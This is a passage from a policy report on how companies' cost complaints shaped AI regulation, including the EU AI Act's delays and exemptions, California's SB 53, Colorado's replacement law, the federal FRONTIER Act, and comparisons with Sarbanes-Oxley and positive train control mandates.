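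Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director who said he had never needed his company's fairness team because the company was well managed. Researchers had publicly criticised that company several times for racial bias in its algorithms. Interviews with people like him were rare, since both studies mainly interviewed the people asking for changes. The product managers who turned them down might give better reasons than their colleagues remember.

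*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh et al., 2025) suggests that developers sometimes stop reporting results they know how to produce. The researchers scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, from 0 for no information to 3 for a detailed evaluation, and interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. These averages cover only 4 and 11 models, but reporting also declined between successive releases by the same developer.

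Cost probably isn't the explanation, since some of these developers had measured energy use before and had much more money by 2025. One interviewee said that the environment had become "a touchy subject" and that companies didn't want to look bad. For privacy and the working conditions of people who label data, the problem was instead that good methods hardly existed. Another interviewee said that evaluations often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics, "or if regulation forces us". This fits the developer in the example, which bears too little of the harm to test by choice.

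### Doubts about the test and fear of the results

A developer can have good reasons to doubt a test. *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms* (2025) reports interviews with 12 practitioners about published tests for stereotyping and similar harms. Some tests did not measure what the practitioners needed to know. Others were useful, but practical or institutional barriers kept practitioners from using them. Money and staff time can help with these barriers, but they don't make it worthwhile to run a test that measures the wrong thing.

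Fear of the results is harder to remove because an outside assessment has to be able to find wrongdoing. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses outside evaluators working inside a developer, concludes that developers will largely have to accept this risk. They can limit it with confidentiality agreements and a procedure for handling information that a court or authority demands. Developers may also recover some of the expense by reusing the evidence in the reports on internal use that SB 53 requires.

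### A proposal to make safety claims reproducible

*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) addresses both doubtful tests and secret results. It proposes that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, set conditions for papers which claim, for example, that a frontier model is safe enough to release. Companies often publish such conclusions without the prompts or scoring rules that other researchers would need to check them.

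Authors would list each safety claim, describe the exact system and test conditions, and give the evidence needed to repeat the test. They would publish this evidence if it is safe, and otherwise show it to a confidential panel of experts. Authors who can do neither could still describe their result, but they could not use it to conclude that a model is below a danger threshold or ready for release.

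Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections:

- Some evidence is too dangerous to publish. They reply that a panel can examine it in private.
- Companies don't need NeurIPS to influence governments. They reply that companies submit important work there because peer review makes it more credible.
- Companies will publish elsewhere. They reply that companies can make a narrower claim, and that a refusal to share evidence even in private tells readers something about the claim.
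- A result from a test may not hold in real use. They reply that authors must state the test conditions, so that readers can judge how far the result applies.
- Panel members may be biased or leak secrets. They propose fixed terms, rules on conflicts of interest and logs of who has opened which files.

The burden on researchers is not among the five, but the proposal limits it. All authors would answer a screening question that takes minutes, and only those who make a frontier safety claim would fill in the full list, which may take several hours. The confidential panel would start in the second year with at most five papers, which would take reviewers 200 to 300 hours in total. At the rate of $3,000 per expert-day used earlier, that would cost $75,000 to $112,500. Partner organisations, such as government AI safety institutes, would provide the secure computers.

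These figures cover forms and reviews but not extra experiments. Under the checklist, researchers should report a measure of uncertainty with every numerical safety claim, which can mean running a test many times. The checklist also applies to any paper that tests a model for certain dangerous capabilities, so a university group working with a small model could have to complete the same checklist as a large company.

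In *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and ethics researchers ranked lack of time above lack of funding as a barrier to research with human participants. One researcher lost a grant and could not run a planned $300,000 study. Another estimated that a purely computational paper costs less than $1,000. Several hours of paperwork is a noticeable but modest addition to a paper of that kind. An expensive human study would be a far greater burden, but the proposal doesn't require one, and authors who can't afford more evidence can make more limited claims.

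### What a firm can do about a rule it dislikes

Christine Oliver's influential paper *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) describes five ways organisations respond to outside pressure: they acquiesce, compromise, avoid the pressure, defy it, or try to manipulate its source. Oliver expected more resistance when an organisation sees little benefit in complying, faces conflicting demands and expects weak enforcement. The companies Hacker and colleagues interviewed complained of all three.

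| What the firm does | Oliver's term | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Complies | Acquiescence | Empion says it began testing and documenting its systems early |
| Asks for delay | Compromise | A trade body proposes later dates |
| Does the minimum | Compromise | A firm meets the basic requirements and hopes that any fine will be small |
| Changes its product or structure to fall outside the rule | Avoidance | A provider adds a person who approves whatever the software recommends |
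| Leaves the market | Avoidance | A developer does not release a model in the EU |
| Ignores the rule | Defiance | A firm waits until an authority starts checking |
| Lobbies | Manipulation | A company tries to get the law changed |

A firm may do several of these at once, such as preparing to comply while asking for more time. Its choices also give a clue to its motive. A firm that mainly dislikes the expense has reason to look for cheaper ways to comply, while one that mainly fears disclosure may spend heavily to stay outside the rule.

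*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) examines how companies might avoid the AI Act without breaking it. It uses the term "avoision" for conduct that obeys the wording of a law but defeats its purpose and saves the company money. It distinguishes three kinds of avoision and gives a precedent for each.

| Aim | How it might work under the AI Act | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
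| Fall outside the law entirely | Add a human step and argue that the product is no longer an "AI system" | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to alter crops when the EU began regulating genetic modification |
| Qualify for an exemption | Release a model as open source or for research while keeping key details secret | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under an exemption for research |
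| Enter a category with lighter duties | Take a role with fewer duties, or present the system as a lower-risk type | Chrysler designed a car to count as a "light truck" under environmental rules |

The CV-screening start-up could try the human step by describing its rankings as advice that a recruiter can ignore. This argument looks weak because the Act's definition of an AI system explicitly includes systems that produce recommendations. The step might not protect applicants either, since people tend to rely too much on advice from AI.

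Yew and colleagues offer these as predictions, and they found little documented avoidance of the AI Act when they wrote. They name the cost of compliance as the motive and quote the estimates of €400,000 and 17% of development costs. Those estimates overstate how much a company would save by avoiding the Act if it already has a quality management system.

Later evidence is suggestive but ambiguous. Some companies in the Bertelsmann interviews described their products using distinctions that the Act does not recognise, which made the products seem less exposed to it. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) found that developers on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models, rarely mentioned the Act. Some who did wrote that it did not apply to them because their model was not general-purpose, or that users were responsible for complying. Such a statement may be an attempt to avoid the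 Act, but for a small model it may be correct.

Companies also told Hacker and colleagues that they avoided building high-risk products altogether. This is a loss when the product would have been a useful medical tool, but lawmakers may be glad to discourage a system that would have treated job applicants unfairly.

Leaving the market is easier to measure. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* compared release dates with those in the United States. Developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, and both practices generally became less common over time. Meta had the highest rates, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK. These figures don't show why a developer held a model back, but they show that most models reached Europe on time. They are compatible with the App Association's finding that 60% of European and British firms had faced delayed access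 to frontier models, because one late model can affect thousands of firms.

### Telling cost from other motives

The most direct way to check a complaint about cost is to see whether practitioners still object when someone else pays. The invented example shows why this is not enough. Even if a government pays the 10 for the test, the developer gains only 5 and loses 8 to its rival, which leaves it 3 worse off.

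| Change | What the developer gains or loses by testing |
|---|---|
| None | −13 |
| Someone else pays for the test | −3 |
| The rival must test too | −5 |
| Both | +5 |

A developer that turns down a free test may therefore have a sound commercial reason. If it still objects when someone else pays and its rivals have to test too, neither expense nor competition explains the objection. The payment has to cover staff time and any delay as well as the auditor's fee, or the developer can fairly say the test is not free.

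Other offers and questions can identify the remaining reasons:

- *Fear of disclosure.* Offer to keep the results confidential. If the company then agrees, it was worried about who would see them.
- *Unclear requirements.* Offer a completed example or a written ruling on the company's own product. A company that was only unsure what to do should then be able to give a date and a budget.
- *Doubt about the test.* Ask which test the company would accept instead, and what result would make it delay a release. A company with a serious technical objection should be able to answer both questions.
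- *Objection to regulation as such.* Ask whether the company would accept the rule at half the cost. If its position doesn't change at any price, the price is not the reason.
- *Benefits that go to others.* Ask what the company itself would lose if the harm occurred. If the answer is "very little", it has told the truth about its incentives, and lower costs alone may not persuade it.

A real offer of funding gives better evidence than a hypothetical question, because a company that hopes for a subsidy will say that money is the problem. Asking engineers, lawyers and managers separately also helps, as does checking whether the company has done the same work before without complaint.

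Threats to leave similarly need to be checked against what companies do. ITPro's *Startup founders lament 'regulatory friction' despite EU simplification efforts* reports a survey in which 24% of technology founders had moved their headquarters because of regulation or were considering it. The European Commission's research centre estimated that between 3.3% and 4.3% of venture-backed start-ups had moved. These figures cover different groups, and founders who are considering a move may still go, but a regulator who counted all 24% as departures would probably overestimate the loss several times over.

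## How cost objections changed AI rules

Since 2024, lawmakers in Europe and the United States have changed AI rules in three ways after companies objected to the cost. They have postponed rules without changing what they require, narrowed rules so that they cover fewer firms or require less of each, and replaced one law with another that works differently.

Readers can tell which has happened by comparing the starting date, the firms covered, the tasks required and the penalties in the old and new texts. Official descriptions are less useful because politicians can call any of these changes "simplification".

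It can be hard to tell whether an AI rule changed because of cost. The best evidence is an official statement that gives cost as a reason. A record showing that lawmakers dropped a requirement to satisfy opponents is weaker, because opponents of a rule often have several motives. The weakest evidence is timing, such as a change that follows a lobbying campaign.

### Postponement: the EU's high-risk duties

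In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, sent the European Commission an open letter that complained of unclear and overlapping rules and asked for a two-year pause before the AI Act's key duties took effect. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause. Mistral AI also supported the Code of Practice that month, so signing the letter did not necessarily mean opposing the whole Act.

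The Commission changed its position within five months. On 19 November 2025 it published the package that included the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). It proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards and guidance were ready, or at a final deadline if they were not. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the final law sets fixed dates instead. The law delays duties for uses such as hiring by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and duties for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

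The companies therefore got less than the two years they wanted. The duties for general-purpose models had already begun in August 2025, on schedule.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) itself gives cost as a reason for delay. Its preamble explains that standards and national authorities were late, and that keeping the original date would risk "a significant increase in implementation costs". That increase is the extra cost of complying without standards. This supports the companies' complaint about unclear requirements, but it doesn't show that the duties themselves cost too much.

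Fixed dates help a company plan, but the stated reason for the delay was that the standards were late. If they are late again, the duties will start anyway, unless lawmakers agree to another delay. The Regulation sets no deadline for the standards and only calls on the Commission to have support measures ready "in due time". The Commission's guidance on monitoring products after sale is due by 2 September 2027, three months before the hiring duties begin.

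The same law narrowed some duties:

- Lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's stricter regime, as DIGITALEUROPE had asked, but not medical devices. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.
- For medical devices and other regulated products, the Commission must specify by August 2027 which of the Act's duties companies can skip because existing law protects people at least as well.
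- An AI component no longer counts as performing a safety function if its only purpose is, for example, convenience or better performance. It can still count as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property.
- Companies must still support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any particular level. The Commission's estimate of savings assumed that this duty would disappear, so the real savings will probably be smaller.

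Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026.

### How Article 111 turns a delay into an exemption

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly. The original Act also had this rule. Delaying the start date by 16 months gives companies more time and extends this exemption to every high-risk system launched during the delay. The table shows the effect on hiring software.

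| First sold | Buyers | Under the original date | Under the new date |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 | Private employers | Exempt until a significant design change | The same |
| March 2027 | Private employers | Full duties from launch | Exempt until a significant design change |
| March 2027 | Public authorities | Full duties from launch | Full duties by 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| March 2028 | Either | Full duties from launch | The same |

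The European Union clarified in the preamble that a company qualifies for the exemption once it has lawfully sold a single unit, and can then keep selling others of the same type and model without further certification. If the three-person start-up sells its first CV-screening licence on 1 December 2027, it can avoid a six-figure first-year cost that a competitor launching a day later has to pay. The exemption also covers employers who use the older product, because the Act's term "operators" includes deployers.

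How long the exemption lasts depends on what counts as a significant change. The preamble refers both to a design that "remains unchanged" and to a "significant change", so the status of smaller updates is unclear. Replacing the underlying model would probably end the exemption, while correcting a typo in the menu would not. A provider might put off a useful improvement, such as a fix for bias, if it could trigger the full duties.

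*EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) collected critics' views while the law was under negotiation. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, warned that hiring software launched before December 2027 could stay outside the Act "indefinitely". Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and expected companies to launch their riskiest systems early, because those must meet the most requirements.

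The exemption is defensible because it spares companies from redesigning products that were legal when they built them. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to those products, and some customers may insist on a system that meets the newer standard. But the critics are right that the delay enlarges the exempt group and gives companies a reason to launch early. It is not yet clear whether companies will rush products out, but regulators could check by counting launches in the months before December 2027.

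Critics also object to how the Commission gathered its evidence. Soares reports that Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, found that 69% of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. These figures measure access to the Commission but not influence on its decisions. At one consultation event, the organisers polled participants on which provisions were "unnecessarily burdensome and costly for industry". Almost any audience would complain about costs in response to that question, so the answers are weak evidence of how large the costs are.

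Raposo (2026) criticizes the changes from the opposite side. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, she argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the changes are mostly cosmetic. Her criticism and that of the other critics are compatible, because a company that launches in 2028 will face most of the original duties, while one that launched in 2027 may never face them.

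### Narrowing: from SB 1047 to SB 53

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest models to write safety protocols before training, keep the ability to shut a model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. OpenAI opposed the bill. In August 2024, after amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

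Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 the following month. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53 (July 8, 2025)* (Bennett, 2025) quotes a passage from his veto message in which he agreed that the state couldn't wait for a catastrophe, but wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. The passage does not mention cost. Newsom then convened a group of experts, and Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, based SB 53 on their report.

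The audit requirement disappeared in two steps, which makes this a good case of narrowing.

| | SB 1047 (2024) | SB 53 with July 2025 amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | Every year from 2030 | Not required |
| Revenue threshold for a "large" developer | None | $100 million | $500 million |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has one | Not required |
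| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent threat | The same |

In July, the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee had already delayed the audits until 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. It had also added the $100 million threshold to avoid overburdening smaller start-ups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, still opposed the bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and a group of technology trade associations opposed it unless lawmakers amended it further.

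The bill returned to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee on 11 September 2025, after substantial amendments on the Assembly floor (CalMatters transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2025). In its new analysis, the committee wrote that lawmakers had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". The first two changes it listed were the removal of the audits and the higher revenue threshold.

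The evidence is strong that opposition led to the removal of the audit requirement, but weaker that cost did. Even at $600,000, the top of Brundage and colleagues' range for a basic audit, the fee would be 0.12% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold, compared with 0.6% at the earlier $100 million threshold. Raising the threshold had already exempted the firms for which an audit would have been a noticeable expense, so cost is a poor reason for also removing the audit. Doubts about the quality of auditors or fear of what they would find may explain the removal better.

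Other changes also favoured developers. The July version of SB 53 would have made them publish their assessments of the risks from using models internally, but the final law has them send summaries to the state. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* notes that fines under SB 1047 could have reached 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model that used $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation.

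One definition became stricter, however. The July bill counted a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people in a single incident. The final law lowers that number to 50.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, shortly before it passed. The endorsement shows that a large developer could accept the narrower bill, but not whether Anthropic would also have accepted the audits.

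New York's RAISE Act was also scaled back. The version sent to Governor Hochul in 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The final law lowered those limits to $1 million and $3 million but kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

Audit requirements soon returned in another state. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) compares the frontier AI laws of California and New York with Illinois's SB 315, a bill then awaiting the governor's signature. Only the Illinois bill required third-party audits. Companies that operate nationwide may therefore face a requirement in one state even after another state has dropped it.

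### Replacement: Colorado's AI Act

Colorado passed a broad law in 2024 on AI used for important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and housing. It required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most deployers also had to run a risk-management programme and assess the system's impact every year. Governor Jared Polis signed it but warned in a letter that compliance would be complex and the law could hold back innovation. Legislators later postponed its start from February to June 2026.

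They replaced it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed a law that mainly requires companies to tell people about their use of AI. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

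This change alters how the law is supposed to protect people, as well as narrowing it. Under the 2024 law, a company had to look for discrimination itself. A job applicant who receives a notice learns that software was used in the decision, but can rarely tell whether the software treated other people better. The people affected therefore have to find any discrimination themselves, while the company saves the cost of testing.

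The evidence that cost drove the change is weaker for Colorado than for the EU. Polis had complained about the law's burden from the start, but by 2026 the state also faced lawsuits from the US Justice Department and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. The federal government was also threatening to withhold money from states whose AI laws it disliked. Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on the lawsuits. Any of these pressures could have been enough to cause the change, and nobody has published a comparison of what the two Colorado laws cost a typical firm.

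### The federal campaign against state laws

Technology companies have long complained about a "patchwork" of state laws. They want Congress to override these laws with federal law, which is called preemption. The first major attempt, a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, failed in July 2025 when the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill.

President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from receiving some federal broadband money. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the framework that the White House published in March 2026. The framework called on Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens", while leaving general laws such as those on consumer protection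 in place.

"Onerous" and "undue" refer to cost, but a burden can only be undue in relation to what a law achieves. In *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*, EPIC's president argued that the case for preemption lacked evidence and that nothing showed AI companies were unable to comply with existing state laws (Butler, 2025). He added that the industry had put hundreds of millions of dollars into political action committees that year and could make itself heard in the states. This answers the claim that compliance is impossible, but the more common complaint is that it is expensive.

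CCIA, the technology trade association behind the $600 billion estimate, also counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which states enacted 131. The number of bills introduced overstates the burden, since a company has to comply only with enacted laws that cover its products.

CCIA's objections do not always succeed. Broadband Breakfast reports that Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI bill after CCIA asked him in May 2026 to veto it, arguing that it would fragment regulation.

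### Utah's HB 286

Utah's AI bill, HB 286, failed after the White House intervened. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and placed the heaviest duties on those with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) describes the main requirements. Large developers would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days, and whistleblowers could have sued. A chatbot with a million monthly users would have needed a child protection plan if minors were likely to use it.

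A Utah House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the state Senate majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate.

The timing suggests that the letter mattered, but the quoted parts do not mention cost. Cost would also have been a weak objection from the largest developers. California already required them to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days, so the main added expenses would have been the child protection plan and filing with a second state. The more likely reason is that the administration opposed state regulation of AI in general. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the bill, said at a conference on 1 December 2026 that he would bring it back in the coming session.

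### The FRONTIER Act

Congress began work on a federal alternative in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the draft would have required large developers to hire licensed auditors every six months. In return, it would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models for three years.

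Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade associations, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft despite the audits. They may have considered audits acceptable in exchange for preemption. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of trade unions, criticised the limits on state law, and a group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the freeze. Industry was divided, and the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) also lists industry groups among the opponents.

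On 23 July the two representatives introduced the frontier safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. It sorts developers into tiers by their revenue and their spending on AI development, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The amounts include those of affiliated companies and cover the previous 36 months. Developers in each tier also have the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

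| Tier | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; undergo an independent audit every year; register with the government |
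| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Pay a licensed verification organisation to assess continuously whether its safeguards are adequate |

Fines for breaking these duties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and a developer that disobeyed would face fines of up to $10 million per violation per day.

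The tiers keep audit fees small compared with a company's AI spending. A developer at the bottom of the large tier would spend about $333 million a year on AI, and a yearly audit at the price of Brundage and colleagues' basic one would add 0.1–0.2% to that. At the bottom of the very large tier, continuous verification at $5 million a year would add 0.15% to AI spending of $3.3 billion. These percentages leave out the cost of staff time and any changes the auditors demand.

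Counting spending as well as revenue also changes which companies are covered. A company with $100 million in revenue that spends billions on AI would be large under the federal bill but not under SB 53. A laboratory that spends billions but sells nothing would not be in the large tier, because its revenue would be below $50 million. Congress could include such laboratories by basing the tier on spending alone.

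The sponsors presented these limits as a way to reduce the burden. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Representative Scott Franklin as saying that the bill would spare smaller companies "unnecessary federal red tape" and Scott Peters as preferring uniform standards to a "fifty-state patchwork". The new bill reduced one cost by requiring audits once a year instead of twice, but increased another by adding continuous verification for the largest companies. In their statements, the sponsors did not attribute either change to complaints about fees.

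Evidence that developers support such rules is mostly indirect. The praise quoted in *What They're Saying* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan) comes from policy and research groups, including one that promotes AI auditing, not from developers. But *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and third-party auditing. Statements from the companies themselves would be better evidence, particularly if they addressed a specific bill.

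### The change of 19 November

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would stop states from placing new duties on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. Trahan's office gave SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill targeted. States could still regulate the use of AI, protect minors and enforce general laws.

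On 19 November 2026, Trahan published a summary of a revised version with "floor preemption", under which the federal rules would become a minimum and states could keep or pass stricter ones. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting. Developers would also have to disclose any recursive self-improvement (using AI to develop its own successors, largely without people) and submit it to audits. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan had not released the full text by the end of November.

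The argument that a federal law would save companies money is weaker if the law only sets a floor. A developer would then have to meet the federal rules and any stricter state ones, whereas a single national standard would let it stop tracking state rules in these three areas.

The extra cost depends on whether the state rules conflict or merely differ. California allows 15 days to report most incidents and New York allows 72 hours, so a developer that reports everything within 72 hours would normally meet both deadlines, though California requires emergencies to be reported within 24 hours. Real conflicts are more expensive. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, gave the example of online safety laws, some of which require companies to verify users' ages while others restrict the personal information they could use to do so (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead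 on AI Regulation*). State laws on frontier safety are much more alike than these online safety laws.

Schruers also said at the December conference that inconsistent laws are especially costly for small businesses and could drive some services out of certain states. This concern is reasonable for AI laws in general, but it hardly applies to the laws the FRONTIER Act targets, because few small businesses train models with 10^26 operations.

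The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both houses of the next Congress, which may help Trahan's version. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will probably have to reintroduce it. None of the three conference speakers, who included Fiefia and Butler, expected Congress to pass a comprehensive AI law within a year.

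Fiefia said Utah lawmakers were considering whether to make audits compulsory and were worried about conflicts of interest when companies choose and pay their own auditors. Schruers did not reject audits, but said lawmakers first had to define what an audit would measure, and suggested using existing international standards.

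## Comparison with mandates that were postponed

Lawmakers postponed expensive rules long before the AI Act. This section covers three cases: US rules on company accounts, US rules on automatic train braking, and EU rules on medical devices. Each set of rules followed a public failure, and each time companies objected to the cost or asked for more time. Large US companies and the railroads eventually complied, small US companies won an exemption from the most expensive part, and the EU is still rewriting its device rules.

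### Section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron, WorldCom and other companies. Section 404 covers internal controls, the checks a company uses to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, such as having a second person approve large payments. Section 404(a) requires managers to assess these controls every year. Section 404(b) requires an outside auditor to also examine the controls and report on the managers' assessment, a process called attestation.

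In 2003 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates public companies, forecast an average cost of $91,000 a year per company, excluding the outside auditor's fee. A year later, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for auditors, adopted Auditing Standard 2, which determined how much auditors had to check. The SEC had therefore estimated the rule's cost before anyone knew how much work it involved, much as CEPS did with the proposals that led to the AI Act.

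The bills were far higher. In 2005, 217 companies told Financial Executives International, a professional association, that they had spent an average of $4.36 million in the first year. They were large companies, with average revenue of $5 billion, so part of the gap comes from comparing them with an average for all public companies.

Small companies had a different complaint. Fox News' *Sarbanes-Oxley Takes Toll on Smaller Firms* gives figures from a 2006 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Companies worth $75 million or less paid a median of $1.14 in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth more than $1 billion paid 13 cents. These are total audit fees, part of which companies would have paid without the Act.

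The PCAOB replaced Auditing Standard 2 with Auditing Standard 5 in 2007 and dropped procedures it thought unnecessary. In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of a Revised Auditing Standard on Internal Control*, a board member said the main aim was to address concerns about cost, but also defended the benefits. Researchers had found that companies paid about 1.5 percentage points less for capital once their auditors confirmed that they had fixed their control problems. For a company with $50 million of outside capital, that would save $750,000 a year. The finding doesn't apply to companies whose controls were sound all along.

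The revision probably lowered costs, but it is hard to say by how much. In a survey the SEC ran in December 2008 and January 2009, the average cost for companies subject to attestation fell 19%, from $2.87 million before the 2007 reforms to $2.33 million after. But companies and auditors were also gaining experience, which would have saved money even under the old standard. Among companies newly subject to attestation, the audit of internal controls made up a median of 42% of the total audit fee in 2006 and 37% in 2007, a difference that could be due to chance.

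#### Deferral and exemption for small companies

Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares were due to comply from April 2005, but the SEC repeatedly postponed the date. Accounting Today's *SEC's Cox 404 Costs Will Go Down But No More Delays* reports that the SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Congress that costs would fall and that small companies needed no further delay for their managers' first assessment. But the SEC proposed another extension for the auditor's attestation, to December 2009, so that it could study the costs, according to The Accountant. The SEC then moved the date to June 2010 and called this extension final. In July 2010 Congress permanently exempted these companies from attestation.

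The exemption has grown since then. GAO's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) explains that a 2012 law exempted newly listed companies for up to five years if their revenue is below a limit that is now $1.235 billion. In 2020 the SEC added companies with less than $100 million in revenue and less than $700 million in publicly held shares. Managers at all of these companies must still assess their companies' controls.

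GAO also estimated the exemption's savings by looking at 98 companies that outgrew it between 2019 and 2023. Their audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year they became subject to attestation. Fees had already risen by a median of $80,000 the year before, partly because some companies had their auditors start early. The $219,000 increase is about 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $100 million a year.

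Companies must also pay their own staff to prepare for the auditor. One exempt biotechnology company expected its audit fee to rise from $500,000 to $1 million and its internal costs to increase by $400,000. At a House hearing in June 2025, the subcommittee's chair, Ann Wagner, said attestation could cost a small company more than $1 million a year, as Ho reports in *House panel revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as smaller companies cite rising burdens*. The biotechnology company's estimate comes close to that, but the typical rise in audit fees is much smaller. GAO warns that its sample doesn't represent all public companies.

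It is unclear whether the exemption made accounts less reliable. One measure is how often companies have to correct published accounts. In 2014–2016, an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies made a material correction each year, compared with 2.7% of the mid-sized companies that had to have their controls audited. The rate was higher among newly listed exempt companies, at 4.0%, but they are younger. In 2023, exempt companies made 62% of all corrections. They were about half of all companies in 2021, so they probably had a higher correction rate than other companies in 2023.

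Attestation also misses many problems. In a study cited by GAO of companies that later had to correct their accounts, auditors had warned about weak controls at 34% of the companies, either while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. At the other 66%, auditors had approved the controls and changed their opinion only after the problem became public. Exempting companies from attestation therefore removes some protection, but less than it would if attestation reliably caught weak controls.

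### Positive train control

Positive train control brakes a train automatically if the driver is about to pass a red signal, take a curve too fast or enter a stretch of track where people are working. Congress required it on many American lines in October 2008, a month after a commuter train in Chatsworth, California, passed a red signal and hit a freight train, killing 25 people. The deadline was the end of 2015.

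Forecasts of its cost and benefits differed greatly. The table includes figures from *Positive Train Control*, a journal article by Resor, Smith and Patel written before the mandate. It also includes government and industry estimates from two pages published by the BLET, a union of train drivers, and from Occupational Health & Safety's *OIRA Releases Positive Train Control Rule* (2011).

| Source | Forecast cost | Forecast benefits |
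|---|---|---|
| Resor and colleagues | $2.3–4.4 billion to install over five years | $2.2–3.8 billion a year |
| Federal Railroad Administration | $5.5 billion to install and $820 million a year to maintain; $9.55 billion over 20 years in present value | $440 million in safety over 20 years in present value |
| Association of American Railroads | $10–14 billion over 20 years, freight railroads only | At most $413 million in business benefits over 20 years, in addition to safety |

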